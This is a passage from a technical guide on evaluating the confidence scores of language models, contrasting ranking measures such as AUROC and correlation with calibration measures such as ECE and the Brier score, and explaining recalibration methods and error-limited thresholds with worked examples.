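Rank statistics also do not change under nonlinear transformations of the scores, provided the transformations are strictly increasing. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this for AUROC by showing that a strictly increasing function preserves the order of scores and any ties, so every pair of one true and one false claim earns the same credit as before. *proxymate* (2026) extends the argument to Spearman and Kendall correlations.

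The word "strictly" matters because capping scores at 1 can create ties. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount and keeps its AUROC, but this holds only until the scores reach 1. If we add 0.3 to each of the six original scores and cap the results at 1, responses D, E and F all get 1.0. With a factuality cutoff of 0.85, only F counts as factual, and AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.80.

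The correlation also stays the same if a fact-checker wrongly rejects a fifth of the supported claims in every response, but the measured calibration changes. Mean factuality in the example would drop from 0.65 to 0.52, and the original confidence scores, which were about right on average, would look 11 points too high. A checker that is accurate enough for measuring correlation may therefore be too strict or too lenient for testing calibration.

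Giving all six responses a confidence score of 0.65 would match their mean factuality exactly but would not rank them.

Weather forecasters have distinguished these properties for decades. A guide to forecast verification from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) lists attributes of a good forecast described by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Bias compares the mean forecast with the mean observation, association is the strength of the linear relationship, and accuracy is how closely forecasts match what happened. A correlation coefficient measures only association.

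### What a correlation does imply about calibration

A correlation does tell us how widely calibrated scores would have to vary. If confidence is calibrated, responses with a confidence of 0.7 have a mean factuality of 0.7, and so on along the whole scale. The best straight line for predicting factuality from confidence then has a slope of 1. That slope is always

slope = r · (s_f / s_c)

where r is Pearson's coefficient and s_f and s_c are the standard deviations of factuality and confidence. For a calibrated score, s_c must therefore equal r · s_f, and the two means must be equal. The original scores in the table come close, with a slope of 0.93. The new ones have a slope of 4.6, so a difference of 0.01 in confidence goes with a difference of almost 0.05 in factuality.

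If confidence is calibrated, regressing factuality on confidence gives a slope of 1. A score can fail this check even when its average is right. Suppose confidence and factuality have the same mean and the same spread, and their correlation is 0.60. The slope is then also 0.60. If the relationship is linear, responses with confidence 0.20 above the mean have factuality only 0.12 above it on average, so the score is overconfident at the top of its range and underconfident at the bottom. A slope of 1 does not establish calibration either, because a curved relationship can have that slope overall and still be wrong at most levels of confidence.

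### ECE, the Brier score and its three parts

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the claims into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |c_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, c_b is the mean confidence in the bin, and y_b is the share of its claims that are true. The result depends partly on the choice of bins.

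The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each claim's confidence cᵢ and its label yᵢ, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score responds to ranking as well as level, and Murphy showed how to separate the two in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). If claims with the same confidence form a group b, and ȳ is the base rate, then

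Brier score = Σ (n_b/N)(c_b − y_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(y_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum is the calibration error, which uses the squares of the gaps in ECE. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a lower value is better, and it is unrelated to the reliability in Spearman's attenuation formula. The second sum is the resolution, which is large when the groups differ widely in how many of their claims are true. The last term is the uncertainty in the base rate, which depends only on the test set and is highest when half the claims are true. The formula is exact when all claims in a group have the same confidence, and leaves a small remainder for wider bins. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a similar split for every proper score, meaning any scoring rule under which a forecaster does best by stating the true probability.

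Suppose a confidence score gives 0.9 to 50 of 100 claims, of which 40 are true, and 0.6 to the other 50, of which 20 are true. The base rate is 0.60, so the last term is 0.24. The table compares this score with three alternatives for the same claims.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
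| 0.98 and 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.151 | 0.04 | 0.351 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Correlation reflects resolution. In the first three rows, Pearson's coefficient between confidence and the labels is √(0.04/0.24), or 0.41, regardless of the calibration error. More generally, r² is at most the resolution divided by the base-rate uncertainty, and it equals that ratio when the share of true claims rises linearly with confidence.

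ECE has the opposite limitation. It does not measure how well a score separates true claims from false ones, so it gives the constant score in the last row the same perfect result as the score that is both calibrated and informative. The Brier score correctly puts the third row first. It puts the second row last, even though that row ranks claims as well as any other, because someone who reads 0.98 and 0.92 as probabilities would do better with the base rate alone.

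These measures also work for whole responses. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) replaces the share of true claims in each bin with the mean factuality score, and the Brier score becomes the mean squared difference between confidence and factuality. The last term in Murphy's formula is then the variance of the factuality scores.

### Rank-calibration

Many uncertainty scores aren't on a scale from 0 to 1, so ECE doesn't apply to them. When Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, semantic entropy exceeded 100 on some questions. AUROC does apply, but if answers are graded on a scale, it needs a cutoff for which ones count as correct. In the same test, the probability of the whole answer looked worse than the other scores when the cutoff was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8.

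Huang and colleagues propose a standard between ranking and calibration. A score is rank-calibrated if average factuality rises whenever confidence rises, with no requirement about the level. They measure departures from this with the rank-calibration error:

RCE = E | P(reg(C′) ≥ reg(C)) − P(C′ ≥ C) |

C and C′ are the confidence scores of two randomly drawn responses, and reg(c) is the average factuality of responses with confidence c. The formula compares a response's rank by confidence with its rank by the average factuality at that confidence.

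To estimate the rank-calibration error (RCE), one sorts the responses by confidence into groups of equal size. Suppose five groups, from least to most confident, have mean factuality scores of 0.40, 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85. The second and third groups are in the wrong order. For the second group, three of the other four groups have higher confidence but only two have higher factuality, a difference of one in four, or 0.25. The third group is also off by 0.25 and the rest by 0, so the RCE, which is the average of these differences, is 0.10. It would be the same whether the groups' mean confidence ran from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.95 to 0.99.

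If mean confidence in these five groups is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the Pearson correlation across them is 0.94, despite the dip. A strong correlation therefore doesn't guarantee rank-calibration. A perfectly rank-calibrated score can also correlate weakly with factuality and be almost useless for finding errors, as when 69% of low-confidence claims and 71% of high-confidence claims are true. Even a constant score has an RCE of zero under the definition, although a score that varies continuously at random has an RCE of 0.5.

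For true-or-false labels, Huang and colleagues prove that a strictly monotone function can turn a score into a calibrated probability only if the score is rank-calibrated. In the two-group example above, such a function replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4. They also prove that RCE and ECE can vary independently. For any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

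### Similar correlations, very different calibration

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* shows how much ranking quality and calibration can differ on real long-form answers. The study used three sets of prompts: the 500 people from FActScore, 1,140 LongFact questions on 38 topics, and 7,917 entities from real conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The models tested are now old, but the study is still useful here because it reports both ECE and a rank correlation for the same unrecalibrated scores.

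Three of the methods gave these results for biographies by Llama3-8B. In each case, a response's confidence is the average over its claims.

| Confidence in a claim | Spearman | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 samples that support it | 0.798 | 0.056 |
| The model's own rating from 0 to 10 | 0.738 | 0.257 |
| Supporting samples as a share of those that support or contradict it | 0.714 | 0.358 |

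The third method's correlation is only 0.08 weaker than the first's, but its ECE is more than six times as high, probably because it ignores samples that don't mention a claim. If two samples repeat an invented detail and the other 18 leave it out, the first method gives the detail a confidence of 0.1 and the third gives it 1.0. Other samples seldom contradict an obscure detail, so most claims get a high score. The average factuality of these biographies was 0.475, so if nearly all of the error is overconfidence, mean confidence must have been about 0.83.

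A low ECE does not establish a strong correlation either. On LongFact, two methods had almost the same ECE but different Spearman correlations with factuality. The model's own ratings had an ECE of 0.029 and a correlation of 0.341, while the share of supporting samples had an ECE of 0.030 and a correlation of 0.527.

Calibration can also improve greatly with almost no change in ranking. For claims in biographies, moving from Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B cut the ECE of the model's own ratings from 0.268 to 0.106, while AUROC rose only from 0.711 to 0.732. Changing the confidence formula can do the same. Scoring each claim by the share of supporting samples gave an ECE of 0.100. Using the lower of that share and the model's rating cut ECE to 0.062, while AUROC was 0.83 with both formulas.

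### How averaging hides errors in claims

The ECE values in the table are for whole responses. Across three models, three datasets and five methods, ECE was higher for claims than for responses in 41 of the 45 combinations. In the other four, the two values differed by less than one percentage point. A response score can therefore look well calibrated even when the claim scores behind it are not.

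A model can be calibrated for responses but not for claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel when claims are averaged. Suppose every biography has 20 claims, of which 14 are true. Half the claims have a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and 70% of each half are true. The first half is overconfident by 0.2 and the second underconfident by 0.2, so the ECE for claims is 0.20. Each biography has a mean confidence of 0.7 and a factuality score of 0.7, so the ECE for responses is zero.

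Averaging cannot cancel errors if every claim is overconfident. The results for Llama3-8B's biographies fit this explanation. Averaging reduced the ECE of the share of supporting samples from 0.100 to 0.056, but that of the model's ratings only from 0.268 to 0.257. The largest drop was for Mistral-7B on biographies, from 0.248 for claims to 0.083 for responses. The confidence score in that case was the probability of "true" when the model was prompted to judge each claim as true or false, with the topic as context. The Spearman correlation for responses was 0.797, so both response-level figures would look reassuring to a developer who planned to underline individual claims.

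The study also reports higher Brier scores for claims than for responses, but that is weaker evidence of poor calibration. A single claim is either true or false, while the share of true claims in a biography varies much less. In the earlier hypothetical biographies of 25 claims each, the probability that a claim is true has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across biographies. A score equal to this probability would be perfectly calibrated at both levels, yet its Brier score would be about 0.19 for claims and 0.0075 for responses.

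Amit and colleagues found that calibration on SALT was fairly stable between small and large units. They recalibrated the scores before measuring ECE, and recalibration removes much of the error that would otherwise cancel in an average. Their finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for biographies.

### A low ECE from scores near the base rate

The audit of Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues is useful here because it reports every part of the Brier score. For 842 short factual and mathematical questions, the audit had all three kinds of confidence score: stated confidence, a probe on the model's internal states, and agreement among ten sampled answers. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly.

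| Confidence score | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the confidence scores by ECE reverses their ranking by Brier score. Agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, which far outweighed its larger calibration error. Always stating the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improves on that by 15% and agreement by 28%. Their resolutions imply correlations with correctness of roughly 0.40 for stated confidence and 0.56 for agreement, so choosing by correlation here would have led to the more useful score, and choosing by ECE to the less useful one.

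Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.50. Ghosh and colleagues produced these values by converting the models' verbal labels, such as "fairly confident", into probabilities and then calibrating them separately for each model and question set. Calibrating a weak signal pulls it towards the average accuracy, so the clustering is partly a result of the method. Some of the remaining resolution may come from differences in difficulty between the question sets. The low ECE is weak evidence about the calibration of raw stated confidence, which was 90 or higher in most of the audit's numerical answers.

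### Accuracy, reasoning and overconfidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) can improve simply because a model gets more answers right. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.05, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Something similar may explain a result from SALT. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions of the same architecture and size trained to reason before answering. Reasoning training improved precision by 78.2% and ECE by 60.8% but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.61. Prompting the ordinary models to think step by step had smaller effects in the same directions.

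Amit and colleagues then tested whether reasoning improved ECE other than by raising accuracy. The rise in precision accounted for the improvement, and the remaining effect of reasoning was not significant (p = 0.567). This leaves little evidence that reasoning made the models better at judging their own answers, though it doesn't prove that the remaining effect is zero.

The fall in AUROC may depend on how SALT measures confidence, since it uses only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* explains that once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer should be C, the token probabilities for a final "C" are heavily biased. The model is then mostly copying, so a wrong answer can have as high a probability as a right one. Agreement between separate samples might not be affected in the same way.

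*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* also shows that confidence can rise clearly with accuracy and still be too high. Across 11 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test and underconfident on easier science and reading questions, so the nine-point average gap understates their overconfidence on hard questions.

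The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, a test that gives the model a person's sex and minimum age and asks it to guess the person's age at death. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. US life tables give the actual probability.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Average actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
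| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence rose by 46 points between the hardest and easiest versions, while the actual probability rose by 82. Confidence also tends to respond less to difficulty than accuracy does in people, and the researchers attribute this pattern partly to noise.

On LifeEval, models with stronger correlation were also better calibrated. The five reasoning models, whose confidence correlated much more strongly with the actual probability, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. A strong correlation is therefore some evidence of good calibration, but the Llama3-8B results show that a particular score can correlate strongly and still be very poorly calibrated.

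### When ranking is enough

Many researchers deliberately don't measure calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. Both signals may still rank right answers above wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. An editor who only has to decide which claims to check first needs only that ranking, so ECE would penalise a fault that doesn't affect the editor's work.

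*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) gives a stronger version of this reply: "Discrimination is the hard part. Calibration is the fixable part." A score that ranks claims poorly lacks information, and no order-preserving function can add it. *proxymate* concludes that one should replace such a score instead of adjusting it. A score at the wrong level may need only rescaling. In the example with 100 claims, changing 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.4 removed all of the calibration error without reducing resolution. A developer should prefer a score that ranks well at the wrong level to one that always states the base rate.

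This is a good reason to report correlation or AUROC first. But a score that could be recalibrated is still miscalibrated until someone does it, so the raw scores aren't safe to read as probabilities. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) therefore considers AUROC inadequate for autonomous systems, which act on the reported number itself.

The repair also works fully only if average factuality rises with confidence across the whole scale. Where it dips, an order-preserving function can at best flatten the dip. Huang and colleagues instead used a method that can reorder scores, which cut the RCE of GPT-3.5's semantic entropy on one reading-comprehension dataset from 0.100 to 0.037. Recalibration can also worsen the ranking, as Amit and colleagues found with the method that had the lowest ECE on SALT.

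Some tasks that seem to need only a ranking also depend on the level of the scores. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested a system that had three models answer each question and kept the answer with the highest confidence. With semantic entropy as the score, the chosen biographies had an average factuality of 0.484, below the 0.502 of the best model alone. Mistral-7B, the least factual of the three at 0.403, supplied 37% of them. Even if a score ranks each model's answers well, the system can pick a less factual model's answer because that model's scores are generally higher. Semantic entropy also ranked answers less well than the better methods in the study, so the difference in level may not be the only cause. A score that combined both agreement and the models' judgements of their own claims raised the average to 0.556.

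Recalibration needs labelled claims that resemble those it will later be applied to. Suppose a developer fits the values 0.8 and 0.4 on the 100 claims above, of which 60% were true, and then applies them to more obscure topics where only 30% are true. Assume the score separates true from false claims just as well as before, so two thirds of true claims and a quarter of false ones still get 0.8. AUROC is still 0.71, but now only 53% of the claims given 0.8 are true, and only 16% of those given 0.4.

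## Testing and correcting calibration

Testing calibration, like testing correlation, requires claims that have both a confidence score and a factuality label. The claims should come from questions that were not used to choose the confidence score. A researcher who also plans to correct the scores needs two sets of claims, one for fitting the correction and one for testing it. All claims from the same question must go in the same set, because claims about the same person tend to share errors.

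### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram has one point for each bin of claims with similar confidence, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The table gives the points for 500 invented claims, each from a different question.

| Confidence | Claims | True | Share true | 95% interval |
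|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.91 |

All five points lie below the diagonal, by 0.13 to 0.30. The dip at 0.80 is well within the noise. The diagram should show the intervals and the number of claims in each bin, because a point based on ten claims can vary widely by chance.

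The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20 here, but with real scores it depends on the choice of bins. If a bin is too wide, opposite errors within it cancel. Suppose equal numbers of claims have confidence 0.82 and 0.88, and 92% of the first group and 78% of the second are true. A single bin from 0.80 to 0.90 has no gap between average confidence and accuracy, while two narrower bins that separate the groups each have a gap of 0.10.

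Narrow bins, by contrast, inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated score has gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance, and ECE counts every gap as positive. With 1,000 claims whose confidence is close to 0.7, a perfect score would have an ECE of about 0.026 with five equal bins, 0.045 with 15 and 0.082 with 50. A study should therefore report ECE for several numbers of bins, preferably with equal counts in each. A score built from five samples can take only six values, so each value can be its own bin.

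A bootstrap over questions gives an interval for ECE, but the interval tends to sit too high, since resampling adds more noise to the gaps. It helps to simulate a perfect score for comparison:

1. Keep the confidence scores, and replace each label with a random one that is "true" with probability equal to the claim's confidence.
2. Compute ECE with the same bins.
3. Repeat a thousand times. If the observed ECE is inside the usual range of the simulated ones, the test has not detected miscalibration.

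The simulated labels are independent, so this version suits data with one claim per response. The signed difference between mean confidence and the share of claims that are true has no upward bias, and its bootstrap interval is easy to interpret.

The study should report the Brier score too. The AUROC for the 500 claims is 0.68, but the Brier score is 0.257, which is worse than the 0.240 the model would get by always stating the base rate of 0.60 as its confidence.

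### When the target is a share of true claims

A calibrated confidence of 0.8 for a whole response means that its expected factuality score is 0.8, but it is easy to misread as an 80% chance that the response is entirely correct. If a response has 20 claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is about 1%.

The mean also doesn't show how much the responses vary. Responses with a confidence of 0.8 might all have a factuality of 0.8, or half might have 1.0 and half 0.6. *Calibrating Long-form Generations From Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats both confidence and correctness as distributions over a range of scores, which can distinguish the two cases. A simpler option is to calibrate the probability that a response meets the reader's standard. For example, if a publisher will accept a response only when at least 90%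 of its claims are true, the researcher can label each response 1 if it meets that threshold and 0 if it doesn't, then calibrate the probability of a 1.

A confidence score calibrated for the average response can be overconfident about the average claim if long responses are less accurate. For example, if one response makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 40 claims, 24 of them true, their mean factuality is 0.80, but only 34 of the 50 claims, or 68%, are true. A study has to state whether it tested calibration per response or per claim.

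### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A miscalibrated score may still be informative. Bouchard and colleagues found that PageRank, one of their graph-based scores, had some of the best AUROCs for claims but an ECE consistently above 0.6. The ECE is probably high because PageRank values sum to 1 over the whole graph, which makes each claim's score very small. Such a score needs a function that converts it into a probability.

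Two common methods use the logit, ln(c / (1 − c)), which stretches the scale from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Temperature scaling divides it by a constant T:

logit(p) = logit(c) / T

Platt scaling also shifts it:

logit(p) = a + b · logit(c)

Here c is the raw confidence and p the corrected one. If a score isn't between 0 and 1, Platt scaling uses the raw score in place of logit(c). Both methods choose their constants to minimise the log loss on the fitting set, which is the average over all claims of −ln p for true claims and −ln(1 − p) for false ones. An ordinary logistic regression of the labels on logit(c), without regularisation, does this. It is Platt scaling if it includes an intercept and temperature scaling, with slope 1/T, if it doesn't. For whole responses, factuality scores between 0 and 1 can replace the labels in the same loss.

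Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of true claims never falls as confidence rises. It starts with the share of true claims at each confidence level. Wherever a level has a lower share than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both their pooled share. It repeats this until no decreases remain.

On the 500 claims, temperature scaling gives T = 2.84, and Platt scaling gives a = −0.56 and b = 0.59. A raw confidence of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20. Dividing by 2.84 gives 0.77, which converts back to a probability of 0.68.

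| Raw confidence | Share true | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.400 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.525 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.525 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.700 |
| 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.850 |
| Brier score (raw: 0.257) | | 0.222 | 0.217 | 0.215 |

Temperature scaling does worst on the lowest scores because it can never move a score across 0.5. A raw score of 0.60 stays above 0.5 whatever the temperature T, although only 40% of the claims with that score are true. Platt scaling can correct this because it also fits an intercept. Isotonic regression has the best Brier score on the fitting set, but it was almost certain to do at least as well as Platt scaling there, since it can fit any rising pattern, including noise. Only the test set can show which method is better. Platt scaling is the safer choice with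 a few hundred labels, and isotonic regression becomes worth considering with thousands.

Rounded scores limit what temperature scaling can do. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. One of them, Jev 1.13, rounds to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a constant, but the logit of 1 is infinite, so these scores don't change. The same problem occurs when a language model keeps stating 100% confidence. Isotonic regression can still adjust these scores because it uses only their order, though it can't separate answers that all got 1.00.

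### Which corrections keep the ranking

Temperature scaling and, if b is positive, Platt scaling preserve the order of individual claims, so AUROC and the rank correlations stay the same. Pearson's coefficient can change because the functions are curved. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair but creates ties. In the example, it merges the claims at 0.70 and 0.80, which raises AUROC on the fitting set from 0.675 to 0.679 because those two groups were in the wrong order. On new claims, merging them could just as easily lower AUROC.

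Correcting the confidence scores of individual claims can change how responses rank by average confidence, even when the claims stay in the same order. For example, one response has two claims scored 0.98 and 0.60, which average 0.79, and another has two claims scored 0.80. After Platt scaling, the first response averages 0.64 and the second 0.56, so the first now ranks higher. A researcher who corrects claim scores should recompute the correlation for responses.

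Binned recalibration is a cruder method that divides the range of raw scores into equal-width bins and replaces each score with the share of correct units in its bin. Amit and colleagues tried it on SALT, the benchmark with exact answers, using 5, 10 or 100 bins fitted on separate data for each combination of model, task and prompt. It gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, for both small and large units, but it made the ranking worse. Units in the same bin become tied, and a bin can get a lower value than the one below it, which is likely when a few hundred units are spread across 100 bins.

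Their two other methods were weak baselines for calibration. One rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the other standardises them and applies an S-shaped function, which sends the average score to 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy. Neither uses labels, so a low ECE would be partly luck. The result is a good reason to check AUROC after binning, but it does not mean that better calibration generally requires worse ranking, since Platt scaling uses labels to calibrate scores without changing the ranking of claims.

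### When the labels are biased

Suppose 80% of claims are true, and the checker rejects 10% of the true ones and accepts 5% of the false ones. It then accepts 73% of all claims (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05). A perfectly calibrated confidence score, with a mean of 0.80, therefore looks 7 points overconfident.

The correlation hardly reveals this. If responses have 50 claims each and their factuality has a standard deviation of 0.15, these errors would lower a true correlation of 0.80 only to about 0.76. The apparent miscalibration also varies along the scale:

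| True share at this confidence | Share the checker reports | Apparent error of a calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 9 points too high |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 7 points too high |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 2.5 points too high |
| 0.10 | 0.135 | 3.5 points too low |

Recalibrating on these labels builds the checker's error into the confidence scores. The fitted function maps 0.95 to 0.86, and the adjusted scores then appear very well calibrated when tested with the same checker. No amount of extra data from that checker would expose the mistake.

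Human labels for a random part of the data can. If m is the share of true claims that the checker rejects, f is the share of false claims it accepts, and q is the share it reports as supported, then

corrected share = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

With the figures above, this is (0.73 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 0.80. The researcher can apply the formula to each bin of a reliability diagram, or to the output of a function already fitted on the checker's labels. A researcher who has only the audit's overall confirmation rates (the shares of accepted and rejected claims that turn out to be true) should not apply them to every bin, because these rates change with the share of claims that are true. In this example, 30% of all rejected claims are true, but in a bin where 95% of claims are true, 67% of the rejected ones are. Applying the overall rates to that bin would give 0.89 instead of 0.95.

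The formula assumes that m and f are the same at every level of confidence. But a checker may reject more true claims when they are obscure, and obscure claims tend to have low confidence. To correct for this, people have to label a random sample of claims in each confidence range. The corrected share for a range is the checker's share plus the average difference in the sample, human label minus checker label. With 100 human labels at a true share of 0.80, this gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points, compared with ±8 from the human labels alone. The final test of calibration also needs human labels, from questions outside the fitting set.

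### Subgroups, new topics and new models

A score can be calibrated on average but overconfident about obscure people and underconfident about famous ones. In Brom's audit, the open model Laya sorted voice assistant requests by what the user wanted, such as setting an alarm. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE on 1,000 Portuguese requests from 0.110 to 0.045. ECE was still 0.312 for requests about dates and times, and the median across request types was 0.142.

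The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, as Brom partly acknowledges. The audit used 15 bins, and its smallest groups had only 30 requests, an average of two per bin. With two requests in each bin and a true accuracy of 0.7, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.29. For small groups, mean confidence minus the share true is a better measure. Its 95% interval is still about ±9 points with 100 claims, so it makes sense to choose a few groups in advance and label enough claims in each. Popularity, topic and response length are obvious candidates, as is position in the answer. On SALT, the ECE of raw average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end.

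To test transfer, a researcher keeps the fitted function fixed and applies it to questions from topics left out of the fitting set. Fitting a new function on part of the new topic and comparing the two Brier scores shows how much the old one loses. If the new topic differs only in its base rate, a full refit is unnecessary. When the base rate moves from π to π′, the correction is

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

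In the last example of the previous section, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 were calibrated when 60% of claims were true but not when 30% were. The formula corrects them to 0.53 and 0.16 for the 30% case. It needs only enough labels to estimate the new base rate. However, it works only if the score still separates true claims from false ones as it did before, which is doubtful when the topic changes a lot.

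A calibration function fitted to one model's scores may not suit another's. A 2026 benchmark of long-form scientific question answering covered 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with token probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Some families of reasoning models showed the same pattern and others showed less of it, depending largely on which company had trained them. Stated confidence and scores that combine token probabilities over a whole response were systematically unreliable. Of the four methods tested, only agreement among sampled responses on the final answer was well calibrated.

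That makes agreement a sensible first choice when a response ends in one answer. The result may not carry over to biographies, because they have no final answer and different ways of counting agreement gave very different ECEs on those written by Llama3-8B. It is safest to repeat the calibration test for each new model or model version.

Questions also change over time while the model stays the same. Brom simulated changing streams of requests, with people labelling a random 5% of the accepted answers. Where the change made the model less accurate, choosing the threshold again in each period maintained the target accuracy most often. The comparison was exploratory, but the method adds little work for anyone who already audits a random share of the output.

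### What each use requires

| Use | What the score needs | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Send the least certain tenth to a reviewer | Ranking | Share of all errors found in that tenth |
| Show a probability to a user | Calibration, including in subgroups | Reliability diagram and Brier score on users' questions |
| Keep errors below a fixed limit | A threshold tested on matching data | Upper limit of the error rate above the threshold |
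| Choose among several models' answers | Scores comparable across models | Factuality of the chosen answers |

In Brom's audit, sending the least certain tenth of 1,000 Portuguese requests to a person would have removed 32 of Jev's 53 errors, or about one error for every three requests reviewed. Recalibration with temperature or Platt scaling would leave the same requests in that tenth.

A probability shown to a user has to be calibrated for the questions that similar users ask, so the test questions should come from real use. If the number describes a whole response, it should have a label that makes clear what it measures, such as "about 80% of the statements in this answer are likely to be correct".

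#### A threshold with an error limit

Suppose a publisher will print claims unchecked only if at most 5% are false. People have labelled 1,000 claims as true or false, each from a different response to the publisher's usual questions.

| Threshold | Share printed | False claims printed | Error rate | Upper limit (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% | 6 of 300 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 45% | 14 of 450 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
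| 0.85 | 56% | 25 of 560 | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 65% | 32 of 650 | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 50 of 720 | 6.9% | 8.7% |

Picking the lowest threshold with an observed error rate below 5% gives 0.80. But the observed rate there is only just below 5%, so the true rate on new claims is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. A safer rule, called Learn then Test, fixes the list of thresholds in advance, works down from the highest, and stops when the upper confidence limit on the error rate exceeds 5%. The last threshold before that point is used, which here is 0.90. The publisher then prints 45% of the claims, with an estimated error rate of 3.1%, and sends the other 55% to a person.

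Brom compared the two rules in 190 evaluations, drawing thousands of labelled samples in each. Picking the threshold by its observed accuracy missed the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples in 147 evaluations, while Learn then Test did so in none. Learn then Test needs about 60 labelled items above the threshold for a target of 95% accuracy and about 300 for 99%, even if all of them are correct. Several claims from one response provide less evidence than the same number from different responses.

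Biased labels can make a limit on the error rate impossible to meet. If a checker rejects 10% of true claims, the measured error rate will be at least 10% at every confidence threshold, even if every claim is true.

The guarantee also holds only for data like the labelled sample. Brom tried thresholds for 99% accuracy on new requests from the same dataset. For one version of Laya, whose accuracy was just one point lower on the new requests, Learn then Test missed the target in 30% of the samples. Ordinary typing errors caused Jev to miss a 95% target in 9 of 12 conditions.

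Changing the language had a similar effect, even with good calibration. Jev's ECE was at most 0.030 in all 52 language versions of the dataset, but a threshold chosen in English for 95% accuracy held in only 8 of the other 51. Jev was about 96% accurate in English, so the threshold accepted nearly everything, which misses the target in any language where overall accuracy is below 95%. A stricter rule is to accept only items with a confidence of at least 0.95. If the score is calibrated in a language, the accepted items will be at least 95% accurate on average, but the system will answer fewer items.

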